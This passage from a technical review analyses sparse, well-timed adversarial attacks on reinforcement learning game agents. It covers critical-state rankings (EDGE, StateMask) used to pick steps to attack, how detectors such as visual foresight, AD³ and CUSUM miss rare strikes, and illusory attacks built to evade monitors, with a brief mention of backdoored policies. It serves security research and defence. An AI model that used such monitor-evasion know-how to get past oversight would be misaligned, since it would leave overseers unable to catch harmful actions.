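In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, a trained teacher agent watches a student agent learn the same game and can tell it the right action at most n times. With the method they call importance advising, the teacher speaks up whenever it has advice left and

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a) ≥ t,

where the Q-values are the teacher's own and t is a threshold. They credit the formula to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

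An attacker could use the same procedure to cause mistakes instead of preventing them, as the teacher does. It has two advantages over Lin and colleagues' rule, because it takes the budget as an input and uses Q-values directly, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a softmax temperature. The threshold still has to be tuned, and Torrey and Taylor tried ten values for each teacher.

One task was Pac-Man, where the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice. That is about half the steps in one good game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. When teacher and student were the same kind of agent, saving advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start. Results were better still when the student announced its next action and the teacher gave advice only to correct a mistake in an important state.

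Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and −40, so the value gap between the best and worst actions is 50. If the student was about to take the second-best action, advice raises its expected return by only 1. Similarly, if a perturbation can induce only the second-best action, a strike lowers the victim's expected return by only 1. An attacker therefore needs to know what the victim will do after the perturbation, just as a teacher needs to know what the student would do without advice.

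Torrey and Taylor also tested a teacher that had to predict the student's next action from its past behaviour. When the two agents were alike, the teacher predicted correctly 79% to 86% of the time and did better than with importance advising. In a pairing where the agents saw the game differently, its accuracy fell to 61% and it did slightly worse than with importance advising. An attacker who relies on a substitute agent must also guess what another agent will do, and probably wastes strikes when the guess is wrong.

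Research on advice later moved from using thresholds to learning when to advise, and research on attacks made a similar change. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) trained teachers to decide when to use their limited advice.

### Picking clips for people to watch

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used Torrey and Taylor's formula to make short video summaries of an agent's play. The program ran 50 games of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps, each built around a state with a large value gap. When a more important state came up, its clip replaced the least important one. An attacker, by contrast, can't take back a strike, so it must judge whether a better moment is still to come.

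The states with the largest gaps often look alike, so Amir and Amir also made a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. The resulting variety helps a viewer, but an attacker may do best by hitting the same weakness repeatedly.

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir showed people clips of two agents and asked them to pick the better player. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. In the first study, with 40 people, participants chose correctly more often when the clips were selected by value gap than when they were selected at random, but the difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second study, with 48 people, the advantage held across the pairs. These studies show that the clips help people judge skill, but they don't test whether a wrong action in those states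 would lose the most points.

Amir and Amir point out that the formula may not suit tasks with many actions, because it counts the worst action even if the agent would never choose it. This can help an attacker if a perturbation can make the agent take that action. Amir and Amir also warn that a poorly trained agent's Q-values may not identify the states that people would consider important.

### Which states should a person check?

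Sandy Huang, who led the 2017 study of the uniform attack, also worked on explaining agents to the people who supervise them. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) offers two ways to find critical states. The first picks states where the policy's entropy is below a threshold. Qu and colleagues used the same rule for attacks a year later, apart from the scaling. The second picks states where the highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. This difference is the same as the lazy-gap with random actions as the default.

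Huang and colleagues also explain why entropy can mislead. Ordinary training may produce a policy that puts almost all its probability on one action in every state, so that every state looks critical. They instead trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much return. Even then, they found the Q-values more reliable than the entropy. An attacker can't choose how the victim was trained, so low entropy is a weaker clue for attackers than it was in this study.

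In the main experiment, 60 people learned about two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed slightly more often, about once every 640 steps, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw each policy's actions in ten critical states, another saw its actions in random states, and a third watched it drive for a minute. Everyone then said how likely they would be to take control in a set of new situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

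An earlier experiment with 72 people used hand-made sets of critical states for Pong, some with deliberate errors. People trusted the agent much less if it chose a wrong action in a critical state. If the set left out a critical state, their trust didn't fall significantly.

Critical states that a ranking overlooks could matter a lot for security. If an agent hasn't learned that a state is critical, its preferences there may be weak, and a small perturbation may be enough to change its action. A ranking based on the agent's own outputs would leave that state out, so an attacker who relied on the ranking would miss a good target, and a defender who relied on it would leave the state unprotected.

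### Predicting the result from recorded episodes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, don't use the agent's Q-values or probabilities at all. Their method needs only recordings of its states, actions and rewards, and it works in four stages:

1. Record many episodes, along with the final reward of each.
2. Use a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, to turn each step's state and action into a list of numbers.
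3. Use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, to turn each list into a single value f_t. The model takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar whole episodes are.
4. Predict the final reward as w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_T f_T, where T is the number of steps. The weight w_t gives the importance of step t.

The main version uses the same weights for every episode, so it ranks positions, such as the 40th step, rather than kinds of situation. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues look for steps that are closely correlated with the important positions.

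A step can help predict the result without affecting it. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. A frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle predicts the lost point perfectly, but an attack at that step is too late to change the result.

The Deep State Identifier, from *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), also starts from prediction, but it needs only video and no record of the agent's actions. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one network learns to predict the return from an episode's frames, and another learns to hide the frames that the prediction doesn't need. The remaining frames, which are enough to predict the return, are the critical ones. Again, these may not be the frames where a different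 action would have changed the return.

Guo and colleagues tested their ranking by changing the agent's actions. They took the top K steps of a recorded episode and found the longest unbroken run among them, with length l. They replayed the episode up to the start of that run, forced random actions until its end, then let the agent finish the game. If the final reward changed by d, and d_max is the largest possible change, the fidelity score is

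log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max).

A lower score is better. For example, if random actions over 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.5), or about −2.3. If they change it by 5% of the maximum, the score is 0. The main tests used three games, Pong and two contests between simulated bodies (You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend), and EDGE had the best score in all three.

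The score measures damage relative to the length of the run, which is close to what an attacker with a small budget wants to know. But the test uses only a single run of consecutive steps, so it can't detect strikes that work together across separate steps, like those at steps 0 and 2 of Yu and colleagues' tree.

### An attack that follows a timetable

Guo and colleagues then used the ranking to attack the agent. They generated explanations for 2,000 games the agent had won, picked the 30 steps that were most often critical, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points in Pong, 35.1 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 43.5 in Kick-And-Defend.

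EDGE was compared with four other ways of ranking steps. Its lead was large only in Pong, where the next best ranking lowered the win rate by 30.3 points. In the other two games, the next best rankings lowered it by 33.9 and 41.2 points, and EDGE's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't show how much random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps would have lowered the win rate.

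This attacker doesn't need to watch the game, because the 30 steps are fixed in advance. The attack can work only if the 40th step of one game resembles the 40th step of the next. Guo and colleagues note that games played by the same agent usually start from similar states. If a game began after a random delay, or the early strikes changed how it unfolded, the later strikes would be mistimed.

### Finding where random actions do no harm

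*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to find steps where the agent could act at random without changing its expected return. It treats the remaining steps as critical.

At each step, the mask sees the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

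|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. A mask that always output 0 would make this difference zero, so training also requires it to output 1 at a minimum share of steps. The importance of a state is the probability that the trained mask outputs 0 there. Across ten games, the mask changed the expected return by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at most.

The set-up closely resembles Yu and colleagues' learned attacker, except that their attacker is trained to lower the return with few strikes, while the mask must intervene often without changing the return. Unlike the lazy-MDP method, StateMask explains an existing agent instead of training a new one. It requires querying that agent and running it in the game, but not access to the agent's weights or Q-values.

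Cheng and colleagues ran a version of the fidelity test on 500 games per agent, with K between 10% and 40% of the steps. They scored it so that higher is better, the reverse of EDGE's scoring. StateMask scored highest in every game. It had an advantage because its training and the test both use random actions, while EDGE learns only from what the agent normally does.

They also attacked each agent in 500 games, following Guo and colleagues' method but fixing the attack rate at 10%. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed when each method chose the steps to attack. DouDizhu is a Chinese card game.

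| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy-gap | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −36.2 | −0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −28.9 | −14.8 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −26.3 |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −0.3 | −25.2 | −18.6 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 |

The Pong result is strong evidence that timing matters even when the attacker doesn't have to fool a network. Random actions at the 10% of steps with the highest state values had almost no effect, while random actions at the same share of steps chosen by StateMask made the agent lose most of its games. Choosing steps by state value had also done no better than random timing against Yu and colleagues' Pong agent.

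In StarCraft II, by contrast, attacks guided by any of the four rankings did great damage, and the differences between rankings were mostly within the variation between runs. Random actions at almost any 10% of steps might be enough to do such damage there.

Cheng and colleagues' version of EDGE did about as much damage in Pong as Guo and colleagues had reported, but in You-Shall-Not-Pass it lowered the win rate by 2.6 points, compared with 35.1 in the original paper. The attacks used different numbers of steps, and the agents may have differed too, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

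The table doesn't test the value gap either. Cheng and colleagues cite *HIGHLIGHTS* and the trust work by Huang and colleagues as sources for the state-value method, but neither ranks states by value. The lazy-gap column is the closest to what Huang and colleagues proposed.

Later work builds on StateMask. *RICE* (2024) simplifies how the mask is trained and uses it to choose states from which to retrain an agent. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the approach to several agents that share information about masked states.

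### What an attacker still has to work out

An explanation method is most useful to an attacker if it can rank a state by importance as soon as the agent reaches it. The table compares the methods on this point.

| Method | What it needs | Can it choose steps during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap (Torrey and Taylor, Amir and Amir) | The agent's Q-values | Yes, with a threshold |
| Entropy or highest minus average Q-value (Huang and colleagues) | The agent's probabilities or Q-values | Yes, with a threshold |
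| EDGE | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Only by following a timetable from earlier episodes |
| Deep State Identifier | Videos of episodes and their returns | Not directly, since it explains a recorded video |
| StateMask | Queries to the agent and practice in the game | Yes |

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that learn from recordings from methods that interact with the agent. An attacker could use the first kind after only watching the agent, but would need a copy to practise on for the second. With only recordings, the attacker could use EDGE or the Deep State Identifier to label the critical frames, then train a classifier to recognise similar frames during play. The classifier would also have to recognise them early enough for the attacker to act before the ball passed the paddle.

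The attacker must then cause the wrong action by altering what the agent sees. Guo and colleagues present their attack as an alternative to "physically unrealistic perturbations" of observations, but an attacker who can overwrite an agent's actions has far more power than one who can only tamper with its camera. None of these rankings measures whether an attacker can induce a harmful action.

Like Grushin and colleagues' tests, a ranking based on random actions can also miss a state where only one of many actions is disastrous.

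Another problem with StateMask is that it judges each step while the agent is already acting at random at many others. Suppose a Pong agent reaches the ball if it makes the right move at either step 10 or step 11. The mask can randomise step 10 as long as it leaves step 11 alone, so step 11 looks critical and step 10 doesn't. If an attacker strikes only at step 11, the agent has already made the right move at step 10 and still reaches the ball, so the attacker must strike at both steps to win the point.

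Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can also miss important states whose effects cancel out. If a random action lowers the return by 5 in one state and raises it by 5 in another, the mask can randomise both without changing the total. Both states then look unimportant, even though an attacker would gain by attacking only in the first.

Some explanation methods consider combinations of actions, which brings them closer to planning an attack. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) mentions a method by Tsirtsis and colleagues that finds the best alternative to a recorded episode by changing at most k actions. If it searched for the worst alternative instead, it would solve the budget problem for an attacker who can overwrite actions. The paper's own method finds the actions in a sequence that matter most for a chosen outcome, such as the agent's failure, so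 it could suit an attacker who wants to cause a particular event rather than just lower the reward. But it requires the probabilities of each action's possible results, which nobody has written down for most of the agents in the attack studies.

### The same ranking in a defender's hands

A developer can use these methods more easily than most attackers, because the developer already has the agent, its training environment and plenty of recordings. The most direct use is to repair the agent's mistakes. Guo and colleagues took games the agent had lost, went back to the five consecutive steps that EDGE identified as most critical, and tried random actions there up to ten times per game. If a replay ended in a win, they stored its actions in a table for the agent to use whenever it reached the same states. Cheng and colleagues instead restarted the game at the critical steps and trained the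 agent further from there.

The gains were small. Guo and colleagues' repairs raised the win rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games, and Cheng and colleagues' raised it by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games in their main results. The attacks had lowered it by 30 points or more. This is probably partly because well-trained agents have few losses left to fix. It is also easier to find an action that loses a game than one that saves it. Repairs based on a poor ranking can even do harm, and those guided by one of the alternatives to EDGE lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 3.7 points.

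Guo and colleagues had more success against a hostile opponent in You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The blocker had learned to fall in a way that made the runner fall too. In lost games, EDGE ranked the steps with this behaviour as the most important. Hiding the blocker from the runner at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points when other methods chose the steps. The defence works only if the runner doesn't need to see the blocker at those steps, which would not be true in every game.

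A ranking can also reduce the number of queries needed for testing. Qu and colleagues' search for a harmful perturbation takes up to 400 queries per frame, so searching every step of a 1,000-step episode could take 400,000 queries. Searching only the 100 highest-ranked steps would take at most 40,000. The developer would learn which of the critical actions an attacker can change, which the ranking alone can't show. It would be sensible to use some of the saved queries to test pairs of steps and randomly chosen steps from the other 900, since the rankings are most likely to have missed something there.

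## Can a monitor detect a handful of perturbed steps?

Lin et al. and Sun et al. claimed that fewer strikes are harder to notice, but neither group ran a detector. Whether they are right depends on the monitor. One blatant strike can set off an alarm if the monitor checks every observation separately, but it adds very little to the total if the monitor sums small irregularities over a whole episode.

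### Checking each step separately

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of clean observations. A drive in Sun and colleagues' TORCS experiments lasts 400 steps. If false alarms are independent, the monitor would raise at least one on about 98% of clean drives (1 − 0.99^400).

For a monitor to raise false alarms in only 5% of clean 400-step drives, its false alarm rate per step, p, must satisfy (1 − p)^400 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.013%, or one step in about 7,800. For a Pong game of 2,499 steps, the rate would have to be about one step in 49,000.

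In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, because whatever triggers one is often still there at the next step. If they came in runs of ten, a 1% false-alarm rate would affect about a third of clean drives instead of nearly all of them, which is still far too many if each alarm stops the car.

A stricter threshold also makes the monitor miss more perturbed steps. Suppose the monitor gives each observation an anomaly score. Clean scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation raises the score by 2. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the monitor detects 37% of the perturbed steps. With a rate of 0.013%, it detects only 5%.

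### Adding up evidence over an episode

A monitor could instead add up the scores and raise an alarm if the total is too high. Random variation partly cancels out across steps, so the total for a clean 400-step episode has a standard deviation of only 20. A hundred perturbations that each add 2 would raise the total by 200, or ten standard deviations, which the monitor would easily detect. A single perturbation would raise it by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is almost impossible to distinguish from random variation.

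The table shows the percentage of attacked episodes in which each monitor raises an alarm. Both monitors raise a false alarm in 5% of clean episodes. A faint perturbation raises the score by 2 and an obvious one by 5.

| Perturbed steps out of 400 | Faint, step by step | Faint, total | Obvious, step by step | Obvious, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 26% | 13% | Over 99% | 35% |
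| 20 | 65% | 64% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In this model, attacks with fewer strikes are harder to detect, as the attackers claim. But a monitor that checks each step can catch even a single strike unless the perturbation is small, so an attacker who uses fewer but larger perturbations may be easier to catch. Sun and colleagues got down to one or two strikes without limiting the size of the perturbation, so their low counts don't show that the attack is stealthy.

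Many monitors use a compromise called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running total, subtracts a small allowance at every step and never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 1, five obvious strikes in a row raise the total to about 20. If ten clean steps separate the strikes, the total usually falls back to near zero before the next one. CUSUM is therefore better at catching a burst, like those of Krish and Rahmati, than the same number of scattered strikes.

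Some detectors also come with mathematical guarantees. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its detector to attackers who switch their attack on and off. Under certain conditions, the detector catches the attack and avoids false alarms with high probability as the number of steps grows without limit, but this guarantee doesn't cover one strike in a 400-step drive.

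### Comparing an observation with a prediction

Three of the researchers behind the strategically-timed attack also published a defence in the same year. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict each frame of a game from the previous frames and actions. At every step, their detector:

1. predicts the current frame;
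2. runs the agent's policy on both the predicted frame and the frame the agent received;
3. adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities;
4. raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The method assumes that the attacker designed the perturbation to fool the policy and not the prediction network. Suppose a Pong agent would choose up, stay or down with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame, but 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 on the frame it received. The total difference between the two sets of probabilities is 0.85 + 0 + 0.85 = 1.7, out of a maximum of 2. If the agent had been undecided, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on the predicted frame, an attacker could change its top action with a total difference of only about 0.1.

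When the frame prediction is accurate, a timing rule that strikes when the agent strongly prefers one action selects the steps where a successful strike is easiest to detect. If the preferred action has a probability of 0.9, replacing it as the top action means lowering its probability to 0.5 or less, which makes the total difference at least 0.8.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector with DQN agents on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They used three perturbation methods with a pixel limit of 0.003 and perturbed each step with probability one half. The detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classifiers. Lin and colleagues report its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of perturbed steps it catches) across a range of thresholds, but not at a fixed false alarm rate.

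A detector's precision on frequent attacks is a poor guide to its precision on sparse ones. Suppose a detector catches 99% of strikes and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean steps. If an attacker perturbs half the steps, 99% of the detector's alarms are correct. If the attacker perturbs one step in 400, only about 20% are correct. Lin and colleagues showed that the difference in action probabilities stays high during attacks lasting 200 frames, but they didn't test detection of a few well-chosen strikes.

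The predictor may work better against a sparse attack, because the earlier frames are clean. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, retested visual foresight against attacks that add one fixed pattern to many different frames. With a pixel limit of 0.01, the defence restored a Pong agent's perfect score of 21 under the gradient-sign attack, but under one of the fixed patterns the agent still lost every point. This is probably because the pattern was also in the earlier frames, so the predicted frame contained it too. An attacker who strikes only once can't corrupt the prediction in this way. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who knows about the detector might have to start several frames early to mislead the predictor, and so perturb more steps.

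Visual foresight is weaker in games with random events. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, which also relied on frame prediction, did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command because the games' random enemies were harder to predict. If a new enemy changes the agent's best action, the detector may mistake the change for an attack, so false alarms would tend to happen when the agent most needs to trust what it sees.

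### Looking for unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues built a detector, AD³, that monitors only the agent's actions and ignores its observations. It uses 12 clean episodes to estimate how often each action follows each other action. During play, it computes the same frequencies for the current episode and compares them with the clean ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. AD³ raises an alarm if the divergence is above a threshold for most of a window of recent steps. It sets that threshold using another 24 clean episodes.

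Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ on DQN, A2C and PPO agents under five attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01. Precision and recall were both perfect in every case in Pong and in 12 of 15 cases in Freeway. Breakout was harder because an agent under attack can lose before AD³ has enough actions to analyze. For the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 under four attacks and 0.2 under the fifth. If the tests included equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means false alarms in about 43% of clean episodes.

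All of these attacks perturbed observations throughout the episode. Tekgul and colleagues say that attacks on a limited number of states are outside the scope of their paper, and AD³ would probably miss many of them. One wrong action changes at most two of the 399 pairs of consecutive actions in a 400-step episode, unless it also changes how the agent plays afterwards. In Freeway, AD³'s recall fell to 0.5 and 0.6 under two attacks on the PPO agent. Tekgul and colleagues attribute low recall to attacks that change few actions, as few as 20–30% in some episodes. Yu and colleagues' learned attacker perturbed only 3.9% of steps in Pong.

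Tekgul and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, but they expect this to make the attack less effective. It does weaken attacks at random or evenly spaced steps, but it weakens well-timed attacks, like those of Yu and colleagues, much less.

### Do the observations fit together?

The number of perturbed steps may be the wrong measure of an attack's stealth. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) considers whether the whole sequence of observations and actions could have come from the real environment. It measures detectability by the KL divergence between the distributions of these sequences without and with the attack. If the divergence is zero, a monitor that sees only this sequence can do no better than guess.

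Suppose a one-step task starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state makes A appear two thirds of the time, which a monitor would notice after enough episodes. The attacker can avoid this by always showing B when the state is A, but showing A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A one third of the time, as it would without an attack. This second attack is weaker, since it leaves the agent with an expected return of 1/6, compared with 0 under the first attack and 1 under no attack.

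For longer tasks, the perfect illusory attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state. It then simulates how the environment would respond to the agent's actions from that false start, and shows the agent the results. Almost every observation may be false, but each is consistent with the one before it. Another version, the ε-illusory attack, learns to do damage while keeping the divergence small.

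Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both attacks against Haider and colleagues' 2023 detector, which learns the environment's dynamics from clean episodes. They combined the detector's scores with a CUSUM rule and set it to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm, with the agent's return in brackets. The conventional attack is the learned adversary from Zhang and colleagues (2021).

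| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 100% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

None of these attacks had a limit on the number of perturbed steps, yet the detector caught the conventional attack almost every time and flagged the illusory ones no more often than it raised false alarms. The illusory attacks usually did less damage, but they still ruined the agent's performance in most of the tasks. Ten participants who watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum also usually spotted the conventional attacks, but they were about as likely to call a video of an ε-illusory attack suspicious as a clean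 one. Perturbing more steps can therefore make an attack harder to detect if the attacker uses the extra steps to keep the observations consistent.

Isolated strikes can create more sudden jumps for a monitor to detect than consecutive ones. Suppose a sensor reports that a car is 0.10 from the centre of the road, then 0.60, then 0.12. The car can't have moved that far in one step, so the false 0.60 reading creates two impossible jumps, one away from the centre and one back. Five isolated strikes could create ten such jumps, while five consecutive strikes whose false readings change smoothly might create only two.

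A monitor's ability to detect these jumps depends on the noise in clean readings. If clean readings are usually within 0.01 of the prediction, a jump of 0.50 is obvious. If they are often 0.05 off, an attacker can hide a jump of 0.03. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't test attacks limited to a few steps, so their high detection rates for the conventional attack don't show that the detector would catch one or two perturbed steps.

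A direct test of the stealth claim would hold the false alarm rate per clean episode constant and vary the attack budget from one step to every step in the episode. It would measure how often the monitor raised an alarm before the damage was done, which is a stricter standard than detecting the attack eventually.

### Detecting a strike before the agent acts

In TORCS, one wrong turn can make the car crash within a few steps. To prevent the crash, a monitor has to check the observation before the agent's action takes effect. Tekgul and colleagues calculated that, once the agent has chosen its action, about 16 milliseconds remain before the next frame in Pong and 8 milliseconds for two simulated walking robots. They used these figures as limits for an attacker, but a monitor that checks observations one at a time has to work within similar limits.

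AD³ is far too slow to detect an attack on a handful of steps. In Pong it ignores the first 400 steps and then needs most of a 200-step window, so the earliest alarm comes after nearly 600 steps. At 67 to 106 steps per point, the agent could already have lost five to eight points. That was soon enough in Tekgul and colleagues' tests, because the agent quit the game after an alarm and they counted only completed defeats as losses. Their DQN agent lost all ten games under each attack without a defence, and none with AD³. Stopping after an alarm would not help if the attack had already caused serious harm, such as a car crash.

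A late alarm can still help if the attack needs more than one strike. In Pong, the Critical Point Attack uses two strikes, so a monitor that detects the first may save the point by blocking the second. The first strike in Yu and colleagues' three-step tree is harmless, and detecting it would also give the monitor a warning.

When a single perturbed step can do serious damage, the monitor needs a safe action to use immediately. Visual foresight provides one by letting the agent act on the predicted frame. Lin and colleagues found that this kept scores high even when the attacker perturbed a large share of steps, whereas switching to random actions after an alarm did not. However, they chose the perturbed steps at random, so the result may not hold when an attacker picks the most damaging steps.

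False alarms also do much less harm when the agent responds by acting on a prediction. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the car would act on a predicted observation at about four steps of a 400-step drive, and would often choose the same action anyway. In Tekgul and colleagues' tests without an attack, the Pong agent still scored 21 with visual foresight, and the Freeway agent scored 32 instead of 34. A defender could therefore use a low threshold for switching to the prediction and a much higher one for stopping the task or calling a person.

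*PolicyGuard* (2026) also defends an agent step by step as it runs, but against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Its tests include Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A backdoored agent may behave normally until the trigger appears, so the monitor must also catch a rare event in time. But the fault is in the policy itself, so success against backdoors wouldn't show that the method can catch small perturbations of an ordinary agent's observations.

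Replacing an observation with a prediction is most dangerous when something unexpected really happens. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the predicted frame may show an empty road, and a false alarm would make the car drive on. Slowing down after an alarm would be safer, because it gives the car more time whether the pedestrian is real or faked. But an attacker could then easily slow the car by triggering alarms on purpose.

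## Can training or certified bounds protect an agent against rare, well-placed perturbations?

If a monitor doesn't detect a perturbation before the agent acts on it, the agent has to resist it or recover from the wrong action. Some researchers have tried to teach agents to do this by training them on perturbed observations, and others have proved limits on how much an attacker can reduce an agent's return. Most of this work assumes an attacker who perturbs every step, so it's unclear how well the results apply to one who perturbs only a few well-chosen steps.

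### Perturbing random steps during training

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, took DQN agents that had almost finished learning Breakout or Pong and continued training them while an attacker perturbed each observation with probability p. The attacker used the gradient-sign method with a limit of 0.004 per pixel (about one grey level). With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. With p at 0.8 or 1, the agents hadn't recovered by the end of the experiment.

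Behzadan and Munir think recovery is delayed because DQN trains on random batches of stored experience, and perturbed observations must build up in the store before they have much influence.

The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals when nobody attacked them. They also held up better than ordinary agents when an attacker perturbed every observation. Behzadan and Munir didn't test them against an attacker who perturbed only a few chosen steps.

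Kos and Song retrained their A3C Pong agent while perturbing every frame with either random noise or the gradient-sign method. With enough of either, the agent learned to resist gradient-sign attacks, including some much larger or smaller than the perturbations it had trained on. Kos and Song call these results preliminary and warn that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work. Lin et al. and Sun et al. used one such method, C&W, for their timed attacks. Kos and Song also don't report testing the retrained agents against their own value-based attack, which perturbs only about 120 frames.

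### How often random strikes hit the right steps

Random perturbations rarely fall on the steps a good attacker would choose. Yu and colleagues' learned attacker struck at 3.9% of steps in Pong. If the same share of steps is critical during training, only about four in every 100 random perturbations will land on a critical step. This may not matter much for single strikes, because training is long. If each step is perturbed with probability p = 0.2, a million steps would still include about 7,800 perturbed critical steps.

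Random strikes hit a particular combination of steps much less often than a single step. If each step is struck with probability p = 0.2, two particular steps are both hit in 4% of episodes, and five particular steps are all hit in 0.03%.

Training against random strikes also has a different goal from defending against a skilled attacker. The agent learns to maximise its average return, so it may accept a small risk of disaster. Yu and colleagues' three-step tree shows when this happens. Suppose that during training a strike reverses each of the agent's choices with probability p. After going right at step 0, the agent has two options at step 1. One leads to a final choice between 0 and −1, which is worth −p on average. The other leads to a final choice between 1 and −10, which is worth 1 − 11p on average. The agent therefore learns to prefer the second option, despite the risk of −10, when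 p is below 0.1.

The dangerous option has the better average whenever p is below 10%, so an agent trained with p = 5% would still take it, and an attacker with two strikes could leave the agent with −10. An agent trained with p = 20% would take the safer option, where the worst result after two strikes is −1. Frequent random strikes can therefore protect an agent against a rare combination of strikes, because they teach it to avoid places where one mistake is disastrous. But Behzadan and Munir's agents stopped learning well when the strikes became too frequent.

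Developers could also use a ranking of critical states to choose where to restart the agent during training, as *RICE* does. But *RICE* is meant to improve an agent's ordinary performance when training has stalled, so its gains aren't evidence of protection against perturbed observations. To use it as a defence, developers would have to perturb the observations after each restart and then test the agent under attack.

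### Training against an attacker who perturbs every step

An attacker who may perturb every step can also choose to leave some steps alone. If the size limit at each step is the same, every sparse attack is therefore one of the options open to this attacker. It follows that

lowest return under any attack ≤ lowest return under any attack on at most Γ steps.

A guarantee that the agent earns at least 50 under the worst possible attack within a size limit would also cover every sparse attack within that limit, but not sparse attacks that make larger changes. For example, a guarantee for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel doesn't apply to Qu and colleagues' attack, which can turn one pixel from black to white.

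The guarantee also has to cover the worst attack. Testing against the usual uniform attack doesn't establish that, because fewer, well-chosen strikes can do more damage, as in Yu and colleagues' tree.

Preparing for the worst attack on every step can also make an agent too cautious. The table gives invented returns for two policies.

| Policy | No attack | Worst two strikes | Worst attack on every step |
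|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious | 70 | 60 | 50 |

A developer who looks only at the last column would choose the cautious policy, although the fast one is better against an attacker limited to two perturbations.

In practice, training on perturbations at every step hasn't always reduced performance much. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared four ways of training PPO agents on three Atari games. One perturbed every step from the start. Another trained the agent normally for a third of the time and then added perturbations, though the paper is inconsistent about whether these affected all states or only some. A third gradually raised the share of perturbed steps to one half. Each cell in the table gives the average score without an attack, then the score when Wang's attack changed every observation by up to four grey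 levels.

| Game | Ordinary training | Every step | Perturbations added later | Up to half of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 / −5.7 | 98.2 / 97.6 | 98.0 / 97.5 | 96.9 / 82.7 |
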